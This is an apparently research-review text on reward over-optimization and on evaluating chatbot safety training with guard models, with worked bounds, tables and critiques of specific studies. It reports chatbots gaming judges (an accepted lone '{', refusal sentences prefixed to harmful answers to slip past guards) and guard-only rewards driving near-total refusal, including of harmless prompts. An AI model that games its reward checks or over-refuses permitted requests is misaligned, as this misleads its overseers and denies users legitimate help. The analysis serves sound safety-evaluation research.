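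*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a gold model and proxies from a single family, Qwen3, and a small audit with another Qwen3 judge was inconclusive. The paper proposes a further check in which the gold model and a version of it from before its final training judge the same answers from early and late in optimization. If their judgments agree, the gold model's preference may come from tendencies shared across the family rather than from the human votes it was trained on.

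### Adding human-like noise

Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones. According to Coste and colleagues, human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. To imitate this disagreement, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels before training the proxies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested 15%. If two annotators err independently at a rate e, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of comparisons. An error rate of 25% gives 62.5% agreement and a rate of 15% gives 74.5%, so the two studies happen to span most of the human range.

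Coste and colleagues found it hard to see the gold score fall with clean labels, even at N = 12,500, so they used noisy labels to make the drop easier to see. They then combined five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, kept the gold score from falling in best-of-N. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with single proxies when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

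Random flips are a mild form of human error. A proxy with enough data can average them out, because three out of four labels still match the gold model's choice. When people share a mistake, such as a liking for confident answers, a proxy with more data only learns it more thoroughly. The flips were also limited to the proxies' training data and didn't affect the gold scores used for evaluation. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a proxy learns from careless raters, but not what happens when the final judge is wrong.

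Choosing a judge by its test results can also be risky. Of the five proxies, the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons remained robust under optimization, while some with better losses did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust, but their proxies varied much more in size and training data than these five.

### GPT-4o in place of people

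Dai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nearly all earlier studies of the problem use synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. They list their reliance on a synthetic setting as a limitation of their own main experiments, which used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller proxies.

Their method is meant to keep the chatbot within the range of text that the proxy learned from. The proxy has a second output that estimates how likely each token is in its training data. If a response contains a token with a probability below 1 in 10,000, the training algorithm assigns that step the worst possible value. In one run with ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the responses stayed within the range, and on 58% when they didn't. This is fairly direct evidence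 for Gao and colleagues' explanation of their falling gold scores.

For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instead of people to compare the resulting chatbots. After 79 training steps, the chatbot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat the starting chatbot in 50.8% of comparisons. After 158 steps, this had fallen to 46.8%, although the reward was still rising. Over the same period, the win rate for their own method rose from 57.5% to 61.5%.

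They describe the fall as a severe decline, but the evidence for it is weak. The published win rates are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which would give each rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 46.8% is only about one standard error below an even result. The improvement with their own method is much clearer. GPT-4o is also just another model used in place of human raters. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with GPT-4 in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They noticed that its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the two answers, so they added human labelling.

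### When the score measures harm

Gao's curves can't be applied directly to harm rates, because a harm rate has to stay between 0 and 1, while a gold quality score can fall without limit. A harm rate near zero is also much harder to measure. The average of 1,000 gold scores with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.03, which is small next to a peak of 1. But for a harm rate of 0.2%, or two harmful answers in 1,000, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, which is 70% of the rate itself.

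Gao and colleagues set the starting chatbot's average score to zero, which removes any constant error in the gold model. A harm rate can't be shifted this way, because zero has to mean that no answers are harmful. A gold judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers would produce a measured harm rate of 0.5% for a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer.

With yes-or-no labels, the result of optimization depends on how the proxy ranks the answers it passes. Take a prompt to which 90% of a chatbot's possible answers are harmless and 9% are harmful in ways that the proxy recognizes. The last 1% are harmful, but the proxy scores them as safer than everything else. Best-of-N then gives:

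| N | Harm rate by proxy | Harm rate by gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 3.9% |
| 16 | about 0 | 14.9% |
| 100 | about 0 | 63.4% |

This is the harm version of a gold score that improves and then gets worse. If the proxy gave the last 1% the same score as the harmless answers, the gold harm rate would instead settle at 1.1%. The proxy's sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from sensitivity alone which to expect.

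KL is a poor measure of optimization pressure here as well. Discarding every answer that a filter flags produces a divergence of −log(1 − f), where f is the flagged share. If the filter flags 2% of answers, the divergence is only about 0.02, even though the filter may have removed nearly all the harm. Chatbots also tend to refuse harmful requests in similar words, and the best-of-N formula overstates the true divergence when there are so few distinct answers. Plotting harm against N or the number of training steps is safer.

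Most experiments on harm also use off-the-shelf guard models, which were not trained on the gold judge's labels. These models may disagree with the judge before any optimization, so only a later increase in disagreement can be an effect of optimization.

### A nested harm experiment

An experiment on harm could follow Gao's logic by training its own proxies. The researchers would choose a large guard model as the gold judge, preferably one that agrees well with human labels, and freeze both the model and its written policy. They would use it to label 100,000 of the starting chatbot's answers, then hold out 10% of them. If only 1% of the answers were harmful, the proxies would see fewer than 1,000 harmful examples, so the researchers should include many prompts that tend to draw harmful answers and weight the examples to recover the natural rate.

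The proxies should come in several sizes, and at least some should come from a different model family than the gold judge. Each would learn only from the gold labels. The researchers would then rescale each proxy's scores on the held-out answers to match the gold judge's probabilities, so that a 5% score from a proxy corresponds to 5% from the gold judge.

The experiment needs a fixed helpfulness score as well as a harm score, because a chatbot that refuses everything would be rated harmless by both judges. For each prompt, the system would sample N answers, discard those the proxy scores as too risky, and keep the most helpful of the rest, with N rising from 1 to several thousand. A control run would use the gold judge as the filter. If the proxy's run produced more harm by gold labels than the control, the excess would come from the proxy's failure to copy the gold judge. The researchers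 should report both harm rates and the number of false passes at each N.

To find out whether the gold judge itself gets worse as optimization increases, people would have to label random samples of the answers that both judges passed, at N = 1 and at the largest N. More harm in the second sample would mean that optimization had favored harmful answers that both judges miss.

### Mathematics, where the gold label is exact

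In some fields, researchers can check the truth directly instead of using a stand-in. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. Its only reward came from a language model that compared its answer with the correct one. A simple program that the chatbot had no access to separately checked whether the final number was right. The program matched a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses, and all five mismatches were correct answers in the wrong format. The program can therefore slightly understate the chatbot's accuracy, but it is very unlikely to miss cases where the language model accepts nonsense.

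Some judges accepted nonsense. One marked a lone "{" correct on 63% of problems. Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which of these flaws the chatbot would exploit first. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, they multiplied how often the chatbot wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product that answer's exposure. Such answers were rare at first (19 in 174,760), so the researchers added them to the chatbot's earlier training data in varying amounts.

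The experiment had 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the chatbot exploited a flaw in 12 of the runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. All 12 used hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards those that beat the group's average, so an empty answer that the judge accepts gains more when most of the other answers fail.

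A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the chatbot would exploit it. A judge specially trained to check answers was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Yet on hard problems, the chatbot exploited the trained judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

The experiment used a single small chatbot, and in the main runs about a quarter of its earlier training examples were planted empty answers, so the results are little guide to how often such exploitation arises without planting. But before training a chatbot against a guard model, a developer could use the same method to estimate how often the chatbot writes each kind of harmful answer and how often the guard model passes it. Lyu and colleagues knew that every planted string was a wrong answer, so they could measure the acceptance rate exactly. For harmful text, someone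 first has to decide which answers are harmful, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on those labels.

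## A guard model as training reward, checked by a second guard (2025)

Few developers who train a chatbot against a guard model have an exact gold label like the one Lyu and colleagues had for mathematics. A common substitute is a second guard model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes an experiment in which Qwen3Guard supplied the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a chatbot with 4 billion parameters, and WildGuard scored the result. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained WildGuard to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether a response is a refusal.

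### Two rewards

The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B in both of its modes, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. They used only the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of direct and disguised requests that also includes harmless ones. Before this training, Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the training algorithm learns by comparing responses to the same prompt. This left 13,700 samples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

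The first reward, called guard-only, was the coarse one mentioned earlier. It was 1 if Qwen3Guard labeled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when either was labeled "controversial". Since every training prompt was harmful, the chatbot could earn the full reward by refusing every prompt.

The Qwen Team expected this problem and also tried a hybrid reward. It adds a helpfulness score, h, from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

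- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- h otherwise

An unsafe response therefore scores at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. As long as h is above −5, safe answers that aren't refusals score highest, followed by refusals and then unsafe responses.

In one example from the report, a user on the pretext of plotting a thriller asked how someone could make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental. The chatbot described a method and a cover-up before hybrid training, but afterwards gave advice on motive, suspense and consequences instead.

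### Safety, refusal and win rates

The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. The outside judges were WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B, and WildGuard also identified the refusals. The win rate comes from Arena-Hard-v2, a set of difficult general prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Mode and training | Safe by WildGuard | Safe by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Win rate |
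|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only reward made the chatbot almost perfectly safe by making it refuse nearly everything. The hybrid reward raised the chatbot's safety rate, as judged by WildGuard, from about 60% to over 97% while refusals stayed rare. But in reasoning mode, the chatbot's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

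The Qwen Team emphasizes the 97% figure, but Qwen3-235B's ratings showed a much smaller improvement. For direct answers, hybrid training cut the harm rate by 95% according to WildGuard (from 35.3% to 1.9%) and by 74% according to Qwen3-235B (from 52.5% to 13.5%). Qwen3-235B flagged about 1.5 times as many answers as harmful as WildGuard did before training, and seven times as many afterwards.

The judges may disagree because they apply different policies. Qwen3-235B was stricter from the start, and training against Qwen3Guard may have removed the plainly harmful answers that all three models flag, leaving borderline ones that only Qwen3-235B flags. Alternatively, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may miss the same kinds of harm. Qwen3-235B was the harsher outside judge even though it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, which might have been expected to make it the more lenient one. The measured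 rate of remaining harm is about 2% or about 14%, depending on the gold judge.

The Qwen Team also plotted safety and refusal rates over the course of training, using Qwen3Guard to measure both. In the guard-only run, the safety curve is close to a plot of the reward. Its rise shows that training increased the reward, but the curve would also rise if the chatbot were learning to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes. The refusal curve is more informative in that run, because refusals were not part of the reward. The hybrid run's reward did include refusals, so the chatbot could have learned to refuse in words that Qwen3Guard doesn't recognize. The low refusal rates that WildGuard measured at the end of training make this less likely.

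The chatbot's safety improved by WildGuard's measure as well as Qwen3Guard's. But WildGuard scored the chatbot only before and after training, so its scores can't show whether safety peaked partway through and then declined, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

### How refusal produces agreement

After guard-only training, the two outside judges differed by 0.3 percentage points on direct answers, down from 17.2 points before. The judges were the same, but the chatbot had stopped writing the kind of text they disagree on.

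The effect is easy to calculate if both judges pass every refusal. Let r be the share of responses that are refusals. Among the remaining responses, let g be the share that the gold judge finds harmful and p the share that the proxy finds harmful. Then

harm gap = (1 − r) × (g − p)

When 96.6% of a chatbot's responses are refusals, the gap can't exceed 3.4 points, even if the proxy passes every other response and the gold judge flags them all. Close agreement on such a chatbot therefore isn't evidence that the proxy can recognize harm.

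Recognizing a refusal is also easier than judging harm. When Rao and colleagues had people label WildGuard's test set, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harmful responses. Guards disagree fairly often on ordinary responses. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared WildGuard and Qwen3Guard on 467 responses to harmful prompts and found that they disagreed on 9%.

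High agreement between judges can be misleading when a model refuses almost every harmful prompt. In an October 2026 experiment, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues) tested GPT-5.4-mini, which refused at least 97% of harmful prompts in every version of the test. Two judges from different companies agreed on 99.2% of its 2,691 responses, but one flagged five as harmful, the other flagged 19, and only one response was flagged by both. Cohen's kappa was 0.08, close to chance. For Mistral Small 4, which refused less often, the same judges reached a kappa of 0.92.

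The assumption that refusals are harmless can also fail, because a response can begin with a refusal and then comply. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data were labeled "unharmful". They also found that adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful response can make both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard pass it. A chatbot trained to pass one of these guards could therefore learn to add such sentences, which can also get harmful responses past the other guard.

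### Harm among the answers that comply

Dividing the harm rate by the share of responses that aren't refusals gives a rough harm rate for the rest. For direct answers, assuming that all the harm is in responses that WildGuard didn't label as refusals, the results are:

| Training | Largest possible harm gap | Harmful by WildGuard, among non-refusals | Harmful by Qwen3-235B, among non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
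| Before | 87.1 points | 41% | 60% |
| Guard-only | 3.4 points | under 2% | about 9% |
| Hybrid | 94.7 points | 2% | 14% |

Qwen3-235B labeled the hybrid chatbot's responses harmful 45 times as often as the guard-only chatbot's over all prompts, but only about 1.6 times as often among responses that weren't refusals. The guard-only rate among non-refusals is very uncertain because it rests on about seven harmful responses out of 75. Some of those 75 were probably answers to harmless prompts, in which case the harm rate for answers to harmful prompts would be higher.

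This second rate also has a weakness, because a chatbot that refuses more often answers a different set of prompts. For that reason, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) counts usable harmful details over all prompts. But a chatbot can look safe on that measure just by refusing. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) places refusals in the lowest category of its harm scale and warns that harm scores must be read alongside refusal rates. A report on a trained chatbot should therefore give the harm gap over all prompts, the refusal rate, and the harm gap among responses that comply. A comparison of two chatbots should also give the harm gap on prompts that both answered.

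The refusal rate should also be reported separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The Qwen Team published a single rate for each chatbot. If that rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, a chatbot that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would score 90.5%. The guard-only chatbot's 96.6% would then mean it refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. A harm label can't replace this measurement. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), where a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless.

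Including harmless prompts in training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a mixture of harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, with a judge that scores both kinds of failure. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless ones still fell by 10.5%. A later training stage recovered most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals.

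### Guard-only training at four model sizes

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, also trained chatbots on a guard's score alone, but with a different reward. They assumed that a filter would screen the chatbot's answers and replace flagged ones with a refusal. In such a system, the filter makes most of its mistakes on answers near its cutoff. Their guard-only reward is therefore the distance from the cutoff:

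reward = |t − 0.5|

Here t is the probability that Llama Guard 2 assigns to "unsafe". A blatantly harmful answer gets as much reward as a clearly harmless one, because the filter will catch the harmful answer.

The training set had 7,880 prompts, including 3,000 ordinary harmless requests. GPT-4.1 then graded the chatbot and filter together, using grading instructions from OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). It scored helpfulness from 1 (such as an outright refusal) to 4, and harmfulness from 0 to 3. Blocked answers automatically received 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness.

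| Chatbot | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 → 1.40 | 0.27 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 → 2.67 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 → 2.80 | 0.14 → 0.05 |

The smallest chatbot ended up refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Judged on harmfulness alone, it would have tied for the best result. The larger chatbots became less harmful without this problem, so a guard-only reward doesn't always lead to mass refusal.

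Ball and Haupt suggest that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimize the reward in any other way. But size isn't the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10 when they trained it with a weaker guard, ShieldGemma-2B. They ran each training only once and limited answers to 96 tokens, which leaves little room for an answer to turn harmful as it goes on.

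Because the filter removed everything that Llama Guard 2 flagged, all the harm in these scores comes from answers that Llama Guard 2 passed. In this respect, the experiment measures residual harm more directly than the Qwen Team's does. Training reduced that harm at every model size, according to GPT-4.1's scores. Scores from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also showed less harm after training, but it rated the chatbots with 7 and 9 billion parameters as less helpful than before. The conclusion that the larger models lost no helpfulness therefore depends partly on the judge.

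### Which judge is closer to people

Neither study had people label the trained chatbots' answers, so neither showed that its outside judge was closer to human judgment than the guard that supplied the reward. The Qwen Team's own benchmark results give some reason to doubt that WildGuard was closer. On the human-labelled responses in WildGuard's test set, WildGuard had an F1 score of 75.4 (F1 combines the share of harmful responses found with the share of flags that are correct), while the version of Qwen3Guard that supplied the reward scored 79.5 when "controversial" counted as unsafe.

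Training a chatbot against Qwen3Guard favours answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly passes, so it isn't necessarily the better judge of that chatbot, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. WildGuard may still catch some of those answers. But WildGuard was trained mostly on plain refusals and plain compliance, with about 2,300 more complicated responses, so it may find it harder to judge the hybrid chatbot's typical answer, which neither refuses nor gives the harmful details.

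A few hours of human labeling could have settled much of this. The two outside judges' harm rates for the hybrid chatbot's direct answers differ by 11.6 percentage points. If those rates cover all 2,210 test prompts, Qwen3-235B flagged at least 250 answers that WildGuard passed. At one minute each, one person could read 250 answers in just over four hours and find out whether most were harmful or Qwen3-235B was merely strict.

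## Llama Guard as filter and HarmBench as gold in best-of-N selection (2026)

Training changes what a chatbot writes, so judges have to score a new set of answers afterwards. Best-of-N selection only chooses among answers the chatbot has already written, so one labelled pool is enough for every N, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. In August 2026, Wachi and colleagues used such a pool to study a system in which a guard model filters the answers and a reward model picks the best of the rest.

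They studied a failure they call "safety hacking", in which the system returns a false pass, a response that passes the learned filter but breaks the true safety criterion. The term doesn't imply that anyone is trying to fool the filter. If the filter rejects all N responses, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as hacking.

### Contamination and amplification

Harmful responses reach the user in two steps. First, the filter lets some of them through, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The reward model then chooses among the responses that passed. If it tends to give the harmful ones very high scores, the system returns them more often than their share of the pool would suggest, an effect called amplification.

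Suppose 2% of the responses that pass the filter are harmful. A system that picked a passing response at random would return a harmful one about 2% of the time. A system that picks the passing response with the highest reward could return a harmful one much more or much less often. When N is large, the average rewards of harmful and harmless responses matter little, because the selected response comes from the extreme top of the reward range.

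In the earlier example of a flawed proxy, the same model judged safety and ranked the answers, so selection failed only if that model rated some harmful answers as the safest of all. Here the guard model only has to let some harmful answers through the filter. A second model then ranks the answers that pass, using criteria that may have nothing to do with safety. If it tends to rank the harmful ones highest, they can be common among the selected answers even when the guard rarely makes a mistake.

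### The finite-N bound

Wachi and colleagues derive limits on how often this happens for a given prompt. Choose any reward score t. Let a be the probability that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let h be the probability that it is harmful, passes the filter and scores above t. For N independent responses,

P(hacking) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − h)^N

Hacking occurs whenever some false pass scores above t and no safe passing response does, because the highest-scoring response that passed is then harmful. The probability that none of the N responses is a safe passing one above t is (1 − a)^N. This includes the cases where no false pass scores above t either, which have probability (1 − a − h)^N. Subtracting them gives the lower bound on the probability of hacking, (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − h)^N.

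The reverse argument gives an upper limit. If a safe passing response scores above t and no false pass does, hacking can't happen, so

P(hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − h)^N + (1 − a − h)^N

Both limits hold for every t, so one can use whichever value gives the tightest result.

If no safe response can score above t, then a is zero and the lower bound simplifies to 1 − (1 − h)^N. If 1% of all responses are false passes that score above t, the system returns a harmful response at least 63% of the time with N = 100 and at least 99% with N = 500.

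If 0.1% of responses are safe and also score above t, the bound is 57% for N = 100 and 60% for N = 500, but it drops below 1% for N = 5,000. Hacking may still be likely at N = 5,000. A safe response above t is almost certain to turn up, so the outcome depends on whether safe responses or false passes are more common at higher scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that hacking becomes certain in the limit if t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe responses above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of false passes grows without limit.

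A filter's accuracy offers little protection against this. Suppose a chatbot has only two possible answers to a prompt, a safe one it gives 99.9% of the time and a harmful one it gives 0.1% of the time. The filter passes both, and the harmful answer has a slightly higher reward. The filter correctly classifies 99.9% of the chatbot's responses, yet with about 2,300 samples, the system returns the harmful answer 90% of the time.

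### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a case with three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Share | Passes the filter | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False pass | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Correctly rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reward model's score was the true reward plus random error. Harmful responses that passed the filter had low true rewards, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on other responses. With N = 1, 2.3% of the returned responses were harmful, close to the 2.5% of passing responses that were harmful. With N = 8,192, 99.96% of the returned responses were harmful, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20.

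The bound explains this because a safe response needs an error of five standard deviations to score above 1.8, while a false pass needs an error of only 1.6. About one response in 9 million is safe and scores above 1.8, compared with about one in 1,800 that is a false pass and scores above 1.8. For N = 8,192, the lower bound is 98.8%.

In a control run with equally large errors for both kinds of response, hacking fell to zero by N = 32 because the safe responses had the higher true reward. Drawing many samples is not enough on its own to cause hacking. But Wachi and colleagues chose the error sizes, so the simulation doesn't show whether real reward models score false passes this way.

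### Real models on 714 prompts

The main experiment used prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections for testing whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. Removing duplicates left 714 test prompts and 179 validation prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, wrote 256 responses to each prompt.

The filter, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), passed a response only if it gave "unsafe" a probability of at most 5%. A reward model called Beaver ranked the responses that passed. For the true criterion, Wachi and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model that decides whether a response carries out a harmful request. They simulated smaller values of N by shuffling the 256 responses 100 times and taking the first N each time. They repeated the analysis with a different reward model, Skywork, and separately with a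 different filter, Google's ShieldGemma-2B.

Hacking can happen in two ways. Either all the responses that passed are harmful, which Wachi and colleagues call unsafe-only exposure, or safe ones also passed but a harmful one outscored them, a competitive win. The last two columns split the rate for N = 256 accordingly:

| Filter and reward model | Hacking, N = 1 | Hacking, N = 256 | Unsafe-only exposure | Competitive wins |
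|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With N = 1, the reward model makes no selection, so the 9.1% measures only contamination, the share of responses passed by Llama Guard that HarmBench's classifier flagged. Llama Guard passed about 83% of the responses to the validation prompts. If it passed a similar share in the test, about 7.5% of all responses were passed by Llama Guard but flagged by HarmBench's classifier (the passed-harm rate).

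Drawing more responses made unsafe-only exposure rarer, because at least one response was usually safe. With Beaver, competitive wins increased by more than unsafe-only exposure fell. The comparison with Skywork is the most convincing part of the experiment because the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were identical, so the entire difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes from how the two reward models ranked the same text.

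The ShieldGemma result is weaker evidence. Wachi and colleagues set ShieldGemma's cutoff so that it passed about as many validation responses as Llama Guard, and hacking rose by 2.7 percentage points. The two hacking rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the rise would be less than two standard errors of the difference if the rates were independent. Both rates come from the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison more precise than this calculation implies.

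These rates also leave out prompts for which the filter rejected every response. With ShieldGemma, that happened 14.2% of the time for N = 1 and 1.3% of the time for N = 256. Over all prompts, counting an empty result as harmless, hacking rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%, a larger increase than in the published rates. A system that tries 256 times may return a harmful answer where a single attempt would have returned nothing.

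When both safe and harmful responses passed ShieldGemma, a harmful one had the highest Beaver score 35% of the time. Given the 13.8% in the table, both kinds passed for about 39% of prompts. A filter's mistakes can therefore affect many more prompts than its error rate for single responses suggests.

### Why the reward models differ

Beaver's training explains much of its preference. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings alone, and a separate cost model to penalize harm. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a complete, well-organized answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues used only the reward model and relied on Llama Guard to filter out harmful answers.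 Any harmful answer that Llama Guard passed could therefore be rewarded for completeness without being penalized for harm.

Such a reward model doesn't necessarily prefer harmful answers on average. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset with the same separate rankings, reports no significant correlation between helpfulness rewards and whether an answer was safe. The result of the selection experiment depended on the highest Beaver scores, and false passes kept more of those than safe responses did.

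Skywork was trained on a broad mixture of 26 million preference pairs and is good at ranking safe answers first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the version used here scored 96.7 out of 100 on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. That version also selected the more harmless answer in 82.8% of comparisons on a best-of-N test. In the experiment, it worked partly as a second safety filter. A developer who prefers to use one model for safety and another for helpfulness may end up with the riskier combination.

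Skywork's advantage might not last at larger N. Its results only go up to 256 responses, and the bound depends on scores that may be too rare to appear in a sample that small.

### Limiting concentration

Wachi and colleagues also tested a method that relies less on the top score, called constrained pessimistic sampling. It draws a response at random from those that passed, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance. The rewards are first clipped to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate. A response with clipped reward r then gets the weight

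w = max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where λ is set so that the weights average 1. A large β makes the weights nearly equal, which is close to picking at random. A small β puts most of the weight on the top responses.

If a share κ of the passing responses is harmful and C is the average squared weight, then

|P(hacking) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

C can't exceed 1 plus the width of the reward range divided by β, so the limit is the same for every N, but it can be very loose. In the toy problem, κ is 2.5%, the range is 4 wide and β is 1, so the formula limits the hacking rate to 34%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for all N. With β = 0.02, it reached 15.2% at N = 8,192, as the method came closer to taking the top score.

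With the real models and Beaver, this method kept the hacking rate closer to that of random selection. With Skywork, it did worse than plain best-of-N, at 8.7% against 6.8%, because Skywork ranked safe answers first and the method gave up part of that benefit. The method also can't remove contamination, because even with equal weights, the system returns harmful responses in proportion to their share of what the filter passed.

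### How much of the 9.1% is harm

All these hacking rates for real models depend on HarmBench's classifier. Wachi and colleagues also had a second judge, GPT-5-mini, grade the responses for usefulness and safety together, and they say they treat neither judge as ground truth.

*HarmBench* (2024) trained its classifier to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. The classifier looks for a clear instance of the requested behaviour. A real attempt counts even if the code has errors, but a general discussion of the topic doesn't. Llama Guard instead checks whether the text violates a safety policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that HarmBench's criterion can disagree with policy-based moderation, so some of the 9.1% may reflect a difference in definition.

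The rest could include many false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 9.1% would be enough to produce the whole figure. Three comparisons with human labels give very different error rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) used 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply a false-alarm rate of about 16%. *JailbreakBench* (2024) used 200 responses to attacks and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama chatbots.

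| Comparison | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Gao | about 16% | 2.6% |
| *JailbreakBench* | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.6% (6 of 992) | 44% (21 of 48) |

The false-alarm rate in the last row is probably low because most of those attacks failed, so the responses were mainly refusals. All eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were harmless. The other two sets contain many more hard-to-judge responses, and *JailbreakBench* found that the classifier raised many of its false alarms on the 100 harmless examples. Another audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured accuracies as low as 45% on some of its balanced sets.

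At the error rates in the last row, about 15% of the responses that Llama Guard passed would have to be harmful for HarmBench's classifier to flag 9.1% of them. At Gao's rates, the classifier would flag about 16% of them even if none were harmful, which is more than the 9.1% it flagged. The true share of harmful responses could therefore be well above 9.1% or close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's responses probably fall between those in these test sets, with many refusals but also many answers that engage with the request.

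As in the DeepMind study, filtering also makes the remaining flags less reliable. In Wan and colleagues' data, Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the 48 harmful responses, while HarmBench's classifier raised six false alarms. If Llama Guard passed the six responses behind those alarms, at least two-thirds of the classifier's flags on passed responses were wrong, despite its false-alarm rate of 0.6%. These counts are small and the labels come from one annotator, but the same effect could be large in a pool of more than 180,000 responses.

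### Selection can favour false alarms too

The classifier makes more false alarms on some kinds of text than on others, and a reward model can favour the kinds that trigger the most. False alarms could therefore help explain why hacking rose with Beaver. A false-alarm rate that was the same for every harmless response could not explain the rise, because it would add about as much to the measured hacking at N = 1 as at N = 256.

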